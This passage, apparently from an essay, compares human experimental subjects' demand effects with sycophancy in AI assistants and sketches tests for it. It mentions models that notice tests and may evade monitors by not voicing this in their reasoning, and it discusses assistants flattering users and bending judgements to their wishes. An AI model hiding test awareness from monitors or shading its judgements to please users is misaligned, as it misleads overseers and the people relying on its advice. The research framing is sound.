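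A model may show signs of recognising a test without behaving differently as a result. To find out whether its behaviour changes, researchers would have to compare its replies in the test with its replies to similar messages that it takes to be real. A model that can evade monitors may also notice a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so the lack of a mention is weak evidence that it has not noticed.

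Bose's experiment was different again, because the prompt named Asch's study and left the model nothing to detect.

### How the situations differ

Orne's theory is about people who have agreed to take part in an experiment and hope to be useful to science. Assistants have not agreed to take part, and nobody has shown that they want to help science.

Researchers also do not agree on what motive an assistant has, if it has one. Batzner and colleagues note that some researchers describe sycophancy as "specification gaming", in which a system meets its training target in a way its developers did not intend. One team studying the behaviour in 2024 changed its term from "sycophancy" to "agreeableness bias" between two drafts of the same paper. Weber and Cook's four roles are of little use here because they classify subjects by motive.

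A subject responds to the approval of the experimenter in front of her, whereas preference training reflects the choices of many raters whom the user will never meet. An assistant may therefore have learned to say what raters liked on average, and may flatter a user who dislikes flattery. A good subject who misjudged the experimenter could learn of the mistake when he stayed silent on the next card.

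### Serving a request and bending a judgement

An assistant has to work out what its user wants in order to do its job, whereas a subject who works out the hypothesis can spoil an experiment. Li, Wang and colleagues observe that people seldom state their expectations in the first message. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of how its models should behave. It treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value, which allows for other signals. It also lists honesty and transparency among its five values.

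The fault in sycophancy therefore lies in what the assistant lets a user's wish decide, not in inferring the wish. Suppose a tenant asks for help with a letter of complaint to her landlord. Her wishes can properly decide how long the letter is, how angry it sounds and whose side it argues. If she then asks whether she would win in court, her hope of winning should not affect the answer.

A researcher could test this by giving the assistant the same facts from two tenants, one who hopes to win and one who would be relieved to hear that the case is weak. The assistant might reasonably vary its warmth or what it explains first. If it rates their chances differently, it has changed its judgement to suit the tenant.

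Sycophancy is harder to identify in personal choices, because wanting something is often a good reason to choose it. If a user says she has settled on the name Luna for her cat, her preference bears on which name is better for her. Nearly all of Parikh's models agreed more often that Luna was the better choice when the user said this, and many of them may have been giving sensible advice. The agreement would be sycophantic if an assistant praised the sound of "Luna" but would have praised "Willow" just as warmly had she settled on that.
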